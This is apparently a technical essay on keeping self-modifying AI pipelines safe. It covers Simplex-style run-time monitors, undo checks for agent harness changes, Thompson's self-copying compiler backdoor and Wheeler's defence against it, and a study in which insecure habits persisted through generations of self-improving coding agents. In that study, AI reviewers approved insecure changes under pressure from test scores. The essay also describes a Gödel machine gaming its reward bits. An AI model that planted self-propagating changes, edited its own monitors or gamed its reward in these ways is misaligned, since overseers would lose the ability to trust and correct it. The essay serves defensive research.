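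Rules about an AI agent's conduct would take longer to revise, because a person may have to judge each outcome. Anthropic's human review covers about 50 transcripts a week. At that rate, 928 judgements would take more than four months, even if every transcript concerned a core case.

### From sensor settings to training code

Some AI pipelines already count as self-adaptive systems. *Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model* (2022) applies the term to any fully automated process that retrains a model on new data and replaces the old version. But ActivFORMS relies on conditions that only some parts of a pipeline meet.

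| What the method needs | Sensor network | Settings of a serving system | Rewritten training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited set of options | 216 combinations | usually, such as the number of chips in use | no, the agent can write any program |
| Measurable goals | packet loss, energy, delay | delay and cost, but answer quality is harder | speed and loss, but not most of the model's later behaviour |
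| A way to predict each option's effects | fast simulation | simulation of traffic and load | none for behaviour |
| A safe fallback | full power on every route | the previous settings | older saved weights, if someone notices the fault |

ActivFORMS suits serving settings fairly well, and Weyns and Iftikhar give cloud capacity as a classic example of self-adaptation. The main difficulty is measuring answer quality, which Anthropic's own evaluations failed to track during its 2025 serving faults. A loop that tracked only delay and cost could choose a faulty configuration and still meet all its stated goals.

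ActivFORMS suits training code much less well. It needs about a sixth of a second to check one sensor setting, because its simulations take little compute. Checking a change to reward code the same way would mean training a model with it and studying the result 14,979 times, which is not feasible. Small trial runs give some indication of speed and loss. But no available simulation predicts how a changed reward will affect what a large model does in situations its developers haven't tested, so the statistical check has no simulated runs to sample.

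Verification can work even when an AI writes the code. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a language model writes controllers for families of environments, such as buildings with different maps where a robot works. The guarantee comes from probabilistic verification, so it doesn't depend on the language model being right. The verification is possible because someone can describe the buildings and the robot's movements mathematically.

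Weyns and Iftikhar also exclude systems whose components pursue their own goals, because these raise separate questions of trust. They assume that the managed system stays fixed while the loop's models change, since updating both together remains an open problem. An AI agent with its own goals that edited both the training code and the program monitoring it would fall outside the method's scope for both reasons.

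## The Simplex architecture: falling back to a trusted controller

If ActivFORMS finds no acceptable setting in time, it falls back to full radio power on every route. The Simplex architecture bases its whole safety argument on such a fallback. Engineers developed Simplex in the 1990s to upgrade control software without endangering the machinery it ran. It lets an unverified program control a machine only as long as a simpler, verified program could still take over and keep the machine safe.

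*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes three parts:

- the advanced controller normally runs the machine and aims for high performance;
- the fallback controller gives up some performance and keeps the machine within safe limits;
- the monitor checks the machine's state at regular intervals and switches to the fallback before it is too late.

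### The recoverable region

The monitor must act before the machine breaks a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey of such designs by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

The monitor therefore works with a smaller set of states, the recoverable region. Let *A* be the set of allowed states, such as those in which the car has not hit the wall. Let φ(t, x) be the state that the machine reaches from state *x* after the fallback has controlled it for time *t*. The recoverable region is

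R = {x : φ(t, x) is in A for every t ≥ 0}.

The recoverable region depends on the fallback as well as the machine, so weaker brakes make it smaller. A car moving toward a wall at speed *v*, with brakes that slow it at a deceleration of *b*, needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. It is in the recoverable region if the wall is at least that far away.

Hobbs and colleagues simulate a car that starts at rest, 1.75 units from the wall. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1 unit, the monitor checks it ten times a second, and the advanced controller always demands full acceleration. In metres and seconds, the relevant moments are:

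| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance to the wall (m) | Braking distance (m) | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.030 | 0.720 | yes |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.905 | 0.845 | yes |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.770 | 0.980 | no |

The monitor has to switch at 1.3 seconds, while the car is still in the recoverable region, because one more step of acceleration would take it out. If the car brakes from then on, it stops 6 centimetres from the wall. A monitor that checked only the current state would not switch until 1.4 seconds, and the car would hit the wall at about 0.65 metres per second.

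So at each check, the monitor has to predict what state the proposed command would put the machine in by the next check, and allow the command only if that state is in *R*. Real designs add a buffer for sensor errors and slow reactions.

### What needs a proof

The safety argument needs four claims:

1. The machine starts in *R*.
2. The fallback keeps the machine in *R* once it is there.
3. Whenever the monitor allows a command, the machine stays within its limits until the next check and is then in *R*.
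4. Whenever the monitor rejects a command, the switch delivers the fallback's command in time.

Suppose the machine is in *R* at one check. If the monitor allows the proposed command, the third claim implies that the machine will be in *R* at the next check. If the monitor rejects the command, the fourth and second claims together imply the same. This reasoning applies at every later check, so the machine never leaves *R*.

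None of these claims concerns how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so nobody has to prove anything about it. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can also change that controller without repeating the verification, which would be very useful for code that an AI system keeps rewriting. Engineers still want some confidence in the advanced controller, because a bad one could leave the machine safe but useless, with the fallback constantly in control.

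The proof assumes that the advanced controller affects the machine only through its commands. The proof fails if the controller can edit the monitor or crash the computer they share. It also relies on an accurate model of the machine, which the monitor uses to predict the next state.

A system with several controllers may need to switch more than one of them to its fallback at the same time. Phan and colleagues give the example of a small rover whose mission planner has a fallback that sends it back to the last power station when its battery runs low. This is safe only if the return trip uses no more energy than the outward trip. The navigation system's fallback guarantees that, but its advanced controller does not. If only the mission planner switched, the rover could run out of power on the way back.

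### Aviation practice

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS, where the human pilot is the "advanced controller", as their main example of run-time assurance, a term that covers Simplex and related designs.

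Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery manoeuvre now, and takes over when that path comes too close to the terrain. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, which makes it easier to verify and easier for pilots to understand.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot explained that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them unprotected. For a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to define a nuisance activation as one that occurs when at least 1.5 seconds remain before it would be too late to pull up.

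A fallback can also cause harm. With faulty navigation data, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it must not activate when a system it depends on has failed.

Run-time assurance is attractive in aviation partly because the safety targets are too strict to verify by testing alone. In commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" means about one failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of flight tests without a failure. A small monitor and a simple fallback are far easier to verify. In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published the first standard for using this design in unmanned aircraft, followed by a second version in 2021.

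Hobbs and colleagues also ask "who checks the checker?" Supporters of Simplex answer that the monitor should be simple enough to verify thoroughly. The survey advises against using Simplex where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts add cost and can fail.

### Black-Box Simplex: an unproven fallback

Proving the fallback safe is often the hardest part, especially for machines with complicated equations of motion. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with checks while the machine runs. Each step works as follows:

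1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a plan that starts with this command and is meant to keep the machine safe indefinitely.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one.
4. The machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

If the new plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the old plan, which has already passed. Both controllers can therefore make mistakes without endangering the machine. The safety proof assumes that a safe plan exists at the start, that the monitor never accepts an unsafe plan, and that the model of the machine is accurate, including any limits on outside disturbances.

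This proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the fallback always finds one, and the monitor always recognises it as safe.

The design was tested on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and tried to fly straight across it. The fallback used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system that had been analyzed mostly for two aircraft, and the fallback's commands were sometimes unsafe for larger groups. The initial safe plan was for every aircraft to circle clockwise forever, and the monitor required aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

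| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the neural networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but made the aircraft take wide detours. Black-Box Simplex intervened less and let them fly more directly.

The margin in the last row is only half a foot, so the guarantee depends heavily on the model's accuracy. A real aircraft one foot away from its predicted position could break the limit, though it would still be far from a collision. In a separate simulation of seven robots, the monitor allowed for sensor errors and disturbances, and each check took about two milliseconds.

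Aircraft are much slower to simulate. The program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time and made a decision every two seconds. If the work grows in proportion to the number of aircraft, the program could simulate 15 of them only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. That is probably too short, because the check must follow the aircraft until they are all moving apart.

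### Systems with learned components

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026), a research agenda, proposes Simplex as the runtime protection for cars, drones and robots that use large general-purpose models. The learned component proposes actions, but it keeps control only while the monitor can confirm that the conditions for safe operation hold. Otherwise the system blocks or modifies the action, or hands control to a verified fallback such as emergency braking.

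This is a research plan, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves problems unsolved. The monitor may depend on learned perception. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the monitor can apply its rules correctly to an inaccurate description of the scene. Some properties also depend on future behaviour or on facts that no sensor can measure. Developers can use tests to choose the threshold for switching, but a threshold chosen this way provides no formal guarantee. The lack of a guarantee would be a worse problem in an AI pipeline, where almost every threshold for a model's behaviour would have to come from tests.

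### What an AI pipeline could fall back to

A training run is easier to protect than an aircraft in one respect, because operators can pause it at any moment. The weights don't change during a pause, and operators can restore an earlier copy. The natural fallback for serving code is the previous release.

But an earlier version, though familiar, has not been verified. Anthropic's reward-code fault affected several models in a row, so going back one version could have restored the same fault. The parts also have to return to their earlier versions together, as in the rover. For example, older training code may misread data in a newer format.

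The closest published counterpart to Simplex's recoverability requirement applies to an agent's harness rather than its weights. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, August 2026) lets an agent keep a change to its own harness only if a tested program can undo it. Suppose a change raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The new harness contains only the 60, so a capture program must record the 30 before the change is made. If the change instead added a new setting, undoing it means deleting that setting.

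Let *s* be the state of the harness, *m* the change, *w* the capture program and *u* the undo program. Leaving aside a receipt for resources such as new network connections, the requirement is

u(m(s), w(s)) ≈ s,

where ≈ means that the two states match in everything that matters, ignoring details such as timestamps. This must also hold in states other than the one for which the agent wrote the change. In the main experiment, an undo program had to work in all ten development states, then in at least 19 of 20 hidden states similar to them and at least 19 of 20 with a different structure.

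After a failure, the agent can revise the capture and undo programs but not the change itself, so it can't pass by making the change do nothing. The system also records what the change actually affects and rejects the change if the agent's declaration left anything out. In a separate test, this check caught all 300 declarations that Sah and colleagues had deliberately made incomplete.

They asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for one harness change on each of 600 tasks:

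| Result of the first attempt | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Useful and recoverable | 281 |
| Useful but not recoverable | 197 |
| Not useful | 122 |

About 41% of the useful changes therefore failed the recovery test, and a gate that tested only for usefulness would have accepted them all. When the model tried to repair the 197 failures using feedback from the checker, it initially fixed none, mainly because the commands available for undo programs could not restore files or the order of a list. With a larger set of commands, the model repaired 180, raising the number of useful and recoverable changes from 281 to 461.

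The evidence comes from sampled states, so it is weaker than a Simplex proof. An undo program that worked in only 90% of states would pass both hidden tests about 15% of the time. On 300 new tasks, testing programs in 20 development states instead of two cut false acceptances from 16.8% to zero, but also cut the share of tasks rescued from 49.7% to 35.0%.

A simpler method did better than EvoUndo at undoing one change while keeping a later, legitimate one. It saves only the values that the first change touched and then puts them back. When the later change affected a different part of the harness, this method worked in all 300 tests and EvoUndo's generated programs worked in 243. When both changes affected the same part, the simple method worked in 159 tests and EvoUndo in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where the simple method failed. These results support a recoverability requirement, but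 they give little reason to have a model write the undo program when the old values are easy to save.

EvoUndo also covers less than Simplex. It tests whether the harness can return to its old state, but it has no monitor to determine when it should, and the old state may not be safe.

### Deciding when to go back

A short formula gives the last moment for the car to brake, but no comparable formula exists for a training run because no available simulation predicts how the next updates will change a large model's behaviour. Training loss is a poor substitute, since it looked normal throughout BLOOM's ten-day drift.

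Without such a prediction, operators can go back only after someone notices a problem, and by then a lot of work may depend on the fault. If the BLOOM team had restored a copy from before the drift, it would have lost ten days of work on 384 GPUs, or about 92,000 GPU-hours. Anthropic's reward-code fault came to light only after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Removing its effects then would have meant retraining a model already in use.

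Restoring the old files also does not undo effects that have spread elsewhere. Sah and colleagues do not model outside services, and they note that irreversible effects need some form of compensation instead. For example, an agent can't recall a message that somebody has read. If a faulty model has written training data for its successor, withdrawing the faulty model does not change what the successor has learned. Changes and actions that could have such effects have to be checked before they are applied.

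## Thompson's compiler: hidden changes that survive a clean rebuild

Operators who stop trusting a program can rebuild it from source code they have checked, but this works only if the compiler has not been tampered with. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of Unix, explained how a compiler can carry a hidden behaviour into its own next version without any trace in the source code. He had built such a compiler.

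### How a compiler passes on what it has learned

A compiler produces an executable, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next.

Thompson began with a harmless example. Suppose programmers want a C compiler to accept \v as the code for the vertical tab character. They first have to write in the compiler's source that \v means character number 11. Once they have built and installed that compiler, they can replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the installed compiler already translates \v to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later version of the compiler inherits it from the executable that built it.

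A harmful change can persist in the same way. Thompson altered the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source and put both changes into the next version. He could then delete both from the source. After that, people could read all the source code for both programs, find nothing wrong, rebuild everything, and still get a login program that let him in.

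Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against an untrusted program that processes it. His example was a compiler, but he could have used any program that handles other programs, or even the instructions built into a chip, where such a change would be harder to find.

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force report that he could no longer identify. The report was *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), a study of Multics, an early operating system for many simultaneous users. Most of the system's core was written in the language PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. Karger and Schell pointed out that a hidden change in the compiler could therefore maintain itself through a complete rebuild of the system. They estimated that making such a change would cost under $20,000 and noted that a foreign government would readily pay several hundred times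 as much.

Karger and Schell also showed how easily a hidden change can spread through normal distribution. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recount planting one in the Multics development system, though not in its compiler. They made it harmless unless someone altered one more instruction. The manufacturer then shipped it to the Pentagon. Their earlier report hinted at the change, but nobody found it until about a year after that report was published.

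Thompson's compiler reached one other group at Bell Labs. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that the group never detected the attack. Cox (2023), who asked Thompson for the code and ran it, gives a fuller account in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. A bug made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and eventually broke the copying mechanism, which left them with a clean compiler. According to Thompson, they never worked out what they had found. Without the bug, the altered compiler might have lasted much longer. The whole change took 99 lines of code and a 20-line script.

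Compiler attacks have since happened outside laboratories. In 2009, a virus was infecting compilers for the Delphi language, and those compilers then infected every program they built.

### Why ordinary checks miss it

Many compiler developers already build their compiler from source, use the result to build it again, and check that the two latest versions match. This test finds many accidental bugs, but a corrupted compiler passes because it copies its hidden change into each new version.

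Ordinary testing is unlikely to help either, since the hidden behaviour appears only when the compiler compiles particular programs. Experts could in principle read the executable, but industrial compilers are too large for this to be practical. Thompson had also altered the tool people would have used to read his compiler's executable.

Two compilers almost never produce matching executables from the same source, even when neither has been tampered with, because they generate different machine instructions. Ruling out a hidden change by comparing the executables would therefore require showing that they behave identically, and no general procedure can decide that for every pair of programs.

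### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler's defence, diverse double-compiling, avoids this problem by compiling twice. The computer scientist Henry Spencer had briefly suggested the idea in 1998. Wheeler named it, worked out its assumptions, proved that it works under them and tested it on real compilers.

Let *A* be the executable of the suspect compiler and *s* the source code that supposedly produced it. Let *T* be a second, independent compiler for the same language. Write c(s, X) for the executable that results from compiling *s* with compiler *X*. In the simplest case, where *A* is supposed to have compiled itself, the steps are:

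1. Build stage 1 = c(s, T).
2. Build stage 2 = c(s, stage 1).
3. Compare stage 2 with *A*, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will not match *A*, because *T* generates machine code differently. But if *T* compiled *s* correctly, stage 1 behaves as *s* specifies, so it produces the same machine code as an untampered *A* would. Stage 2 should therefore be identical to an untampered *A*.

| Executable | Compiler that built it | Style of its machine code | Hidden behaviour? |
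|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | supposedly an earlier copy of *A* | that of *A* | unknown |
| Stage 1 | *T* | that of *T* | none, if *T* added none |
| Stage 2 | stage 1 | that of *A* | none, if *T* added none |

If *A* contains a hidden behaviour that isn't in *s*, its executable must contain extra or different instructions. The hidden behaviour passes only from one copy of *A* to the next, and *A* took no part in building stage 2, so stage 2 lacks those instructions and the comparison fails. If the comparison succeeds, the attacker must either not have tampered with *A* or have corrupted *T* in a way that produces exactly the same result.

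That second possibility is why the choice of *T* matters. Wheeler calls it the trusted compiler, but it needs to be trustworthy only for this job. It can be too slow for everyday use, lack most features, or even contain malicious code that doesn't affect the two builds. A compiler with a proof of correctness would be a good choice. The defender can also choose *T* late, keep it secret, or repeat the test with several compilers, all of which an attacker would have to corrupt in advance.

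Often a different program, such as an older version with source *s_P*, built *A*. The first step then compiles *s_P*, and stage 2 becomes c(s, c(s_P, T)). Anyone who wants to rule out malicious code must read both *s* and *s_P*.

### What Wheeler proved and assumed

Wheeler wrote the argument in formal logic. An automated program found the proofs and a separate checker, whose own soundness had been proved, confirmed them. They establish three results:

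- If stage 2 equals *A* and the assumptions hold, *A* corresponds exactly to its source.
- If *A* really came from its source in the normal way, and the compiler is deterministic and portable, stage 2 always equals *A*.
- One of the assumptions behind the second result follows from others that may be easier to check, provided there is an earlier compiler that correctly built the parent of *A*.

The first result is the guarantee, and the second makes it useful, because untampered compilers might otherwise rarely pass. The second result also means that a mismatch shows only that some assumption is false, which can happen without malice.

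The trusted base includes *T*, the computers that run the two builds, the program that compares the files, and the way the defender obtains *A* and its source. *T* must translate the parent compiler's source correctly. "Deterministic" means that the same input always gives the same output, so the time of day and leftover values in memory must not affect the compiler's output.

The proof shows only that the executable matches its source, so a malicious source with a matching malicious executable would pass. Wheeler argues that people can then look for problems in the source, which is much easier to read, and know that it describes the program they run. They have to check every version, though, because an attacker could put the self-copying change into one release of the source and remove it from the next, while the executable kept it. A reviewer who compared only the first and last releases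 would miss the change. Wheeler therefore recommends running the test on every release before using that release to compile the next.

### The compilers he tested

| Compiler tested | Trusted compiler | First comparison | Cause of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcc, a small C compiler | GCC | different | a compiler bug and two bytes with no set value |
| An honest Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | identical | – |
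| A deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | different | hidden code aimed at a login program |
| The C compiler in GCC 3.0.4 | Intel's C++ compiler | different | a library that the build had failed to recompile |

The direct test of the method used two Lisp compilers, one of them corrupted, that another researcher had written to study this attack. Both could reproduce themselves, so both passed the ordinary test. Only diverse double-compiling distinguished them, and the differing lines immediately showed that the corrupted compiler checked for a login program.

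The two C compilers matched after Wheeler fixed the causes of the mismatches. In tcc, a ten-byte number was stored in 12 bytes, and the other two held whatever was already in memory. The GCC problem took a long time to trace. GCC's build process copied one library from the previous stage, although its documentation said that everything was recompiled at each stage. The final program was therefore a mixture of two compilers' work.

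Wheeler's test of GCC, a large and very widely used compiler, shows that the method works on a compiler of that size. But he tested a copy he had built himself, so the test does not show that the copies people were already using were clean. He and a colleague had first tried to reproduce the GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but failed because the distributor had not kept enough information about how it built the file.

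Two of the three uncompromised compilers at first failed the check for harmless reasons. Such false alarms are probably the method's main drawback in practice, because a team must investigate every mismatch and may stop looking carefully once it gets used to harmless ones.

### Reproducible builds and tiny starting points

Most of those difficulties disappear if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Common obstacles to this are timestamps, random numbers, and folder names from the developer's machine. GCC, for example, stored the name of its build folder in the finished program, so Wheeler had to use the same folder name both times.

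Reproducible builds are useful even without a second compiler. Several organisations can build a program separately and publish a fingerprint of the result, and a user can check a downloaded copy against all the fingerprints. This detects a file that someone altered after compilation, but not Thompson's change if all the organisations use the same corrupted compiler, because they will all get the same corrupted file.

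*Bootstrapping a C compiler* (2018) describes a different approach, which is to build a compiler without inheriting an old one. The first program only turns pairs of typed digits and letters into bytes, and it is small enough for a person to write its machine instructions by hand. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a full compiler, with readable source at every step. In 2023, GNU Guix, a project that distributes free software, traced its compilers and the thousands of packages built with them back to a starting program of 357 bytes. The build still relied on an existing operating-system kernel and a ready-made program to run the steps, so the code that had to be trusted was far larger than 357 bytes.

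These methods apply directly to the ordinary software in an AI pipeline, including compilers, the program that launches a training run, and the tools that check proofs. Wheeler notes that the "compiler" under test can include the operating system or anything else whose source is available. An independent *T* may be hard to find for the specialised compilers for AI chips. Wheeler tried three newer versions of GCC, and even Intel's compiler could not easily build them.

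Compilers for neural networks can also be subverted, according to *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. The post recommends establishing where every part of the chain came from, including the training data and the order in which the model sees it.

### Contamination across generations of agents

An AI agent that writes its own next version resembles a compiler that compiles itself. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026), Roesner and Kohno found that contamination, here a habit of writing insecure code, could persist through later generations of self-modifying coding agents. They studied three systems that rewrite their own harness but not the model's weights: the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of versions and scores them on coding tests; its successor, Hyperagents; and the Self-Improving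 Coding Agent (SICA).

The researchers' early attempts at contamination with several kinds of insecure code failed. They could contaminate the original Darwin Gödel Machine only after rewriting one of its internal instructions, which a real attacker in their scenario could not do. The original instruction tells the system to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. Its designers wanted to stop the system from specialising too much in its tests, so the protection against contamination appears to have been accidental.

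The effect of the altered instruction depended on the model. Each evolved agent solved ten ordinary tasks three times. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, all 30 solutions were insecure in both runs. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, none were insecure, because the agent wrote an unsafe tool but never used any of the tools it had written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced no insecure solutions, because it kept the default behaviour of its new tools safe.

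The same Claude model gave 30 insecure solutions out of 30 in each of the other two systems. A more capable or more careful model is therefore not enough by itself to prevent insecure solutions, and the design of the harness probably matters a great deal. Roesner and Kohno caution that they often changed the harness and the model together, so they did not isolate the effect of either. They also ran only one or two evolutions per combination, which is enough to show that contamination can happen but not how often.

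The researchers let one contaminated agent from each system keep evolving on different sets of tests to see whether the contamination would fade. At the start, the agents gave 30 insecure solutions out of 30.

| Tests used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tests of the same kind | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security tests | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
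| Tests aimed at this contamination | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Clean tests did almost nothing to remove the harmful habit, since they gave the agent no reason to drop it. General security tests did little better, even though the researchers had added a task on the same weakness. The agents often passed that task without changing how they behaved on others. Only tests designed with knowledge of the contamination worked well, and a defender who does not know what is wrong would not have them. Even then, only Hyperagents removed the harmful instruction completely. In SICA, a milder version remained and could still affect later work.

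The contamination in these agents was easier to detect than Thompson's change, which left no trace in any source file. It was in the agent's own tools and written instructions, where a person or an ordinary code scanner could find it, but it persisted because no step in the process checked for it. Roesner and Kohno say that standard security analysis would easily have caught their examples, though they expect subtler ones to follow.

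They therefore recommend that designers add explicit security guidance, which all three systems lacked, to the instructions for self-improvement. Designers should also add their own tests that reward the properties an agent must keep, so that which version survives never depends only on an outside set of tests. Both the tests and the evolved agents need auditing. A security reviewer should have a veto that the software enforces regardless of the score.

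### Why weights have no equivalent test

In those experiments the weights stayed fixed. When an AI system changes the code or data that trains its successor, the result is a new set of weights. A version of diverse double-compiling for weights would be very useful, but independent training runs do not produce identical weights, so retraining the model on independent software and chips and comparing the results does not work.

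Wheeler's two routes produce the same file because a deterministic compiler's source determines every bit of its output, regardless of the machine it runs on. A training run's output also depends on how the hardware and software round sums, and small rounding differences can grow over a long run because each update starts from the previous update's weights. Even an untampered model would therefore almost certainly fail a bit-for-bit comparison.

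Allowing a tolerance does not solve this, because weights that differ a lot can still behave identically. Take a tiny network with input *x* and output

y = a₁f(w₁x) + a₂f(w₂x),

where *f* is any fixed function. With w₁ = 2, a₁ = 3, w₂ = 5 and a₂ = 1, the output is 3f(2x) + f(5x). Swapping the two units gives w₁ = 5, a₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and a₂ = 3. All four weights have changed, but the output is the same for every *x*. In the other direction, a small change to a few weights can matter a great deal. The defender would have to compare what the two models do on every possible input, which is the kind of problem that Wheeler's method was designed to avoid.

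A developer may be able to reproduce a training run exactly by keeping the chips, software, data order and random numbers the same. But, as when a compiler reproduces itself, a match would not reveal a fault in the shared software, because the fault would affect both runs equally. The check would also take as much compute as the original training.

The second obstacle is that weights have no readable source. Wheeler's result is valuable because, once the executable is known to match the source, people can read the source to find out what the program does. A model's closest equivalent is its training code and data, but nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading the data. Even a perfect proof that certain weights came from certain code and data wouldn't settle that, though it would rule out a secret addition to the training set. Data written by an earlier model, which Anthropic uses,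 could still carry that model's habits in text that looks unremarkable.

### Reviewers that miss the same things

Without an exact comparison, developers depend more on review, and AI systems now do much of it. At Anthropic, for example, Claude reviews code that is mostly written by Claude. Having several reviewers helps much less if they tend to miss the same faults.

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults. If three reviewers err independently, only 0.8% of faults get past all three (0.2³). Now suppose every reviewer built on this model misses the same 10% of faults, and their other misses are independent. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but about 10.1% of faults now get past all three, more than twelve times as many. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't bring that figure below 10%.

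In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write programs to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. This gives reason to expect some shared faults even among programs written separately. Wheeler argues persuasively that this does not undermine diverse double-compiling. Two compilers might share an ordinary bug, but they are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-copying change by accident, and the test needs *T* to be right about only one or two source programs. AI reviewers lack this protection because they must judge many kinds of changes, and ordinary mistakes matter too.

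SICA provides the only direct evidence here about AI reviewers, and it is discouraging. Before SICA adopts a change to itself, three language-model reviewers with different instructions examine it. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed the insecure behaviour as a way to raise the score, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent itself said its new instruction was bad security practice and proposed a safer one. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the insecure instruction stayed in the final version.

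This is weak evidence of a shared blind spot, though, because nobody had asked these reviewers to consider security. Roesner and Kohno therefore added a fourth reviewer, told to veto any change that raised a security problem. In the first generation, it approved the change, reasoning that the tests required it. Half of the agent's solutions to ordinary tasks were then insecure. In the next generation, it objected that the proposal traded security for a better score, and all the resulting solutions were safe. The model could evidently recognise the fault, so the first approval was probably due more to pressure from the test scores than to ignorance. A reviewer from another developer might not share the first model's blind spots, but it could give way to the same pressure if it saw the scores.

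## The Gödel machine and verified compilers: a proof before every rewrite

SICA's security reviewer initially approved an insecure change because the tests seemed to require it. A proof checker can't make such an exception because it accepts only valid proofs. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will make it more successful. The Gödel machine is a mathematical design, not a working system. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose theorems also limit what it can do.

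### The parts of a Gödel machine

The Gödel machine starts with two programs. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code, together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements the machine takes as true. Besides ordinary mathematics, the designer supplies axioms that describe:

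- how the hardware changes its memory from one step to the next;
- the machine's own initial code;
- what the designer knows about the environment;
- the rewards for certain inputs and the costs of computing and acting;
- the utility function, which the machine must maximise.

A typical utility function is the expected total of all future rewards,

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where *t* is the present step, *T* is the last step of the machine's life, and *r* is the reward at each step. Before a rewrite, the machine must prove what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

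u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep running the old code).

The proof searcher can add a line to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording the contents of part of the machine's memory. When the last line is a target theorem, a checking routine transfers control to the rewrite. The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and the checking routine.

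For example, suppose a machine has a million steps left, earns one point per task, and needs ten steps for each task. A rewrite would take 1,000 steps to install and cut each task to five steps. If no other rewrite ever happened, the machine would earn 100,000 points with the old code and 199,800 with the new. But the old code includes a proof searcher that might find a better rewrite later, and the proof has to allow for that. This is easier if the new code keeps the same searcher, because it could then find the later rewrite too.

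Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any rewrite made this way is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. This follows because the value of keeping the old code already includes every rewrite the old code might find. Schmidhuber similarly answers the worry that a good first rewrite could lead to a destructive one later, by arguing that the proof for the first rewrite must already account for its effects on all later rewrites.

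The Gödel machine ignores any improvement that it can't prove with the axioms, time and memory it has, so a "globally optimal" rewrite need not be the best possible program.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. If they did, ordinary logic would let the machine prove any statement, including the target theorem for a disastrous rewrite.

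As in any formal verification, the axioms also have to describe the real machine accurately. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors and suggests a version of the Gödel machine whose theorems hold only with some probability.

The utility function is a bigger problem for safety. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A designer might intend those bits to signal a finished task, but the proofs would concern only the bits. If the machine found a way to make both bits 1 without doing the task, it might be able to prove that using this method was an improvement.

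The machine can change its utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one. This makes the old function hard to replace, whether it is good or bad. If repeating one simple action earns the most reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher and only repeat that action.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

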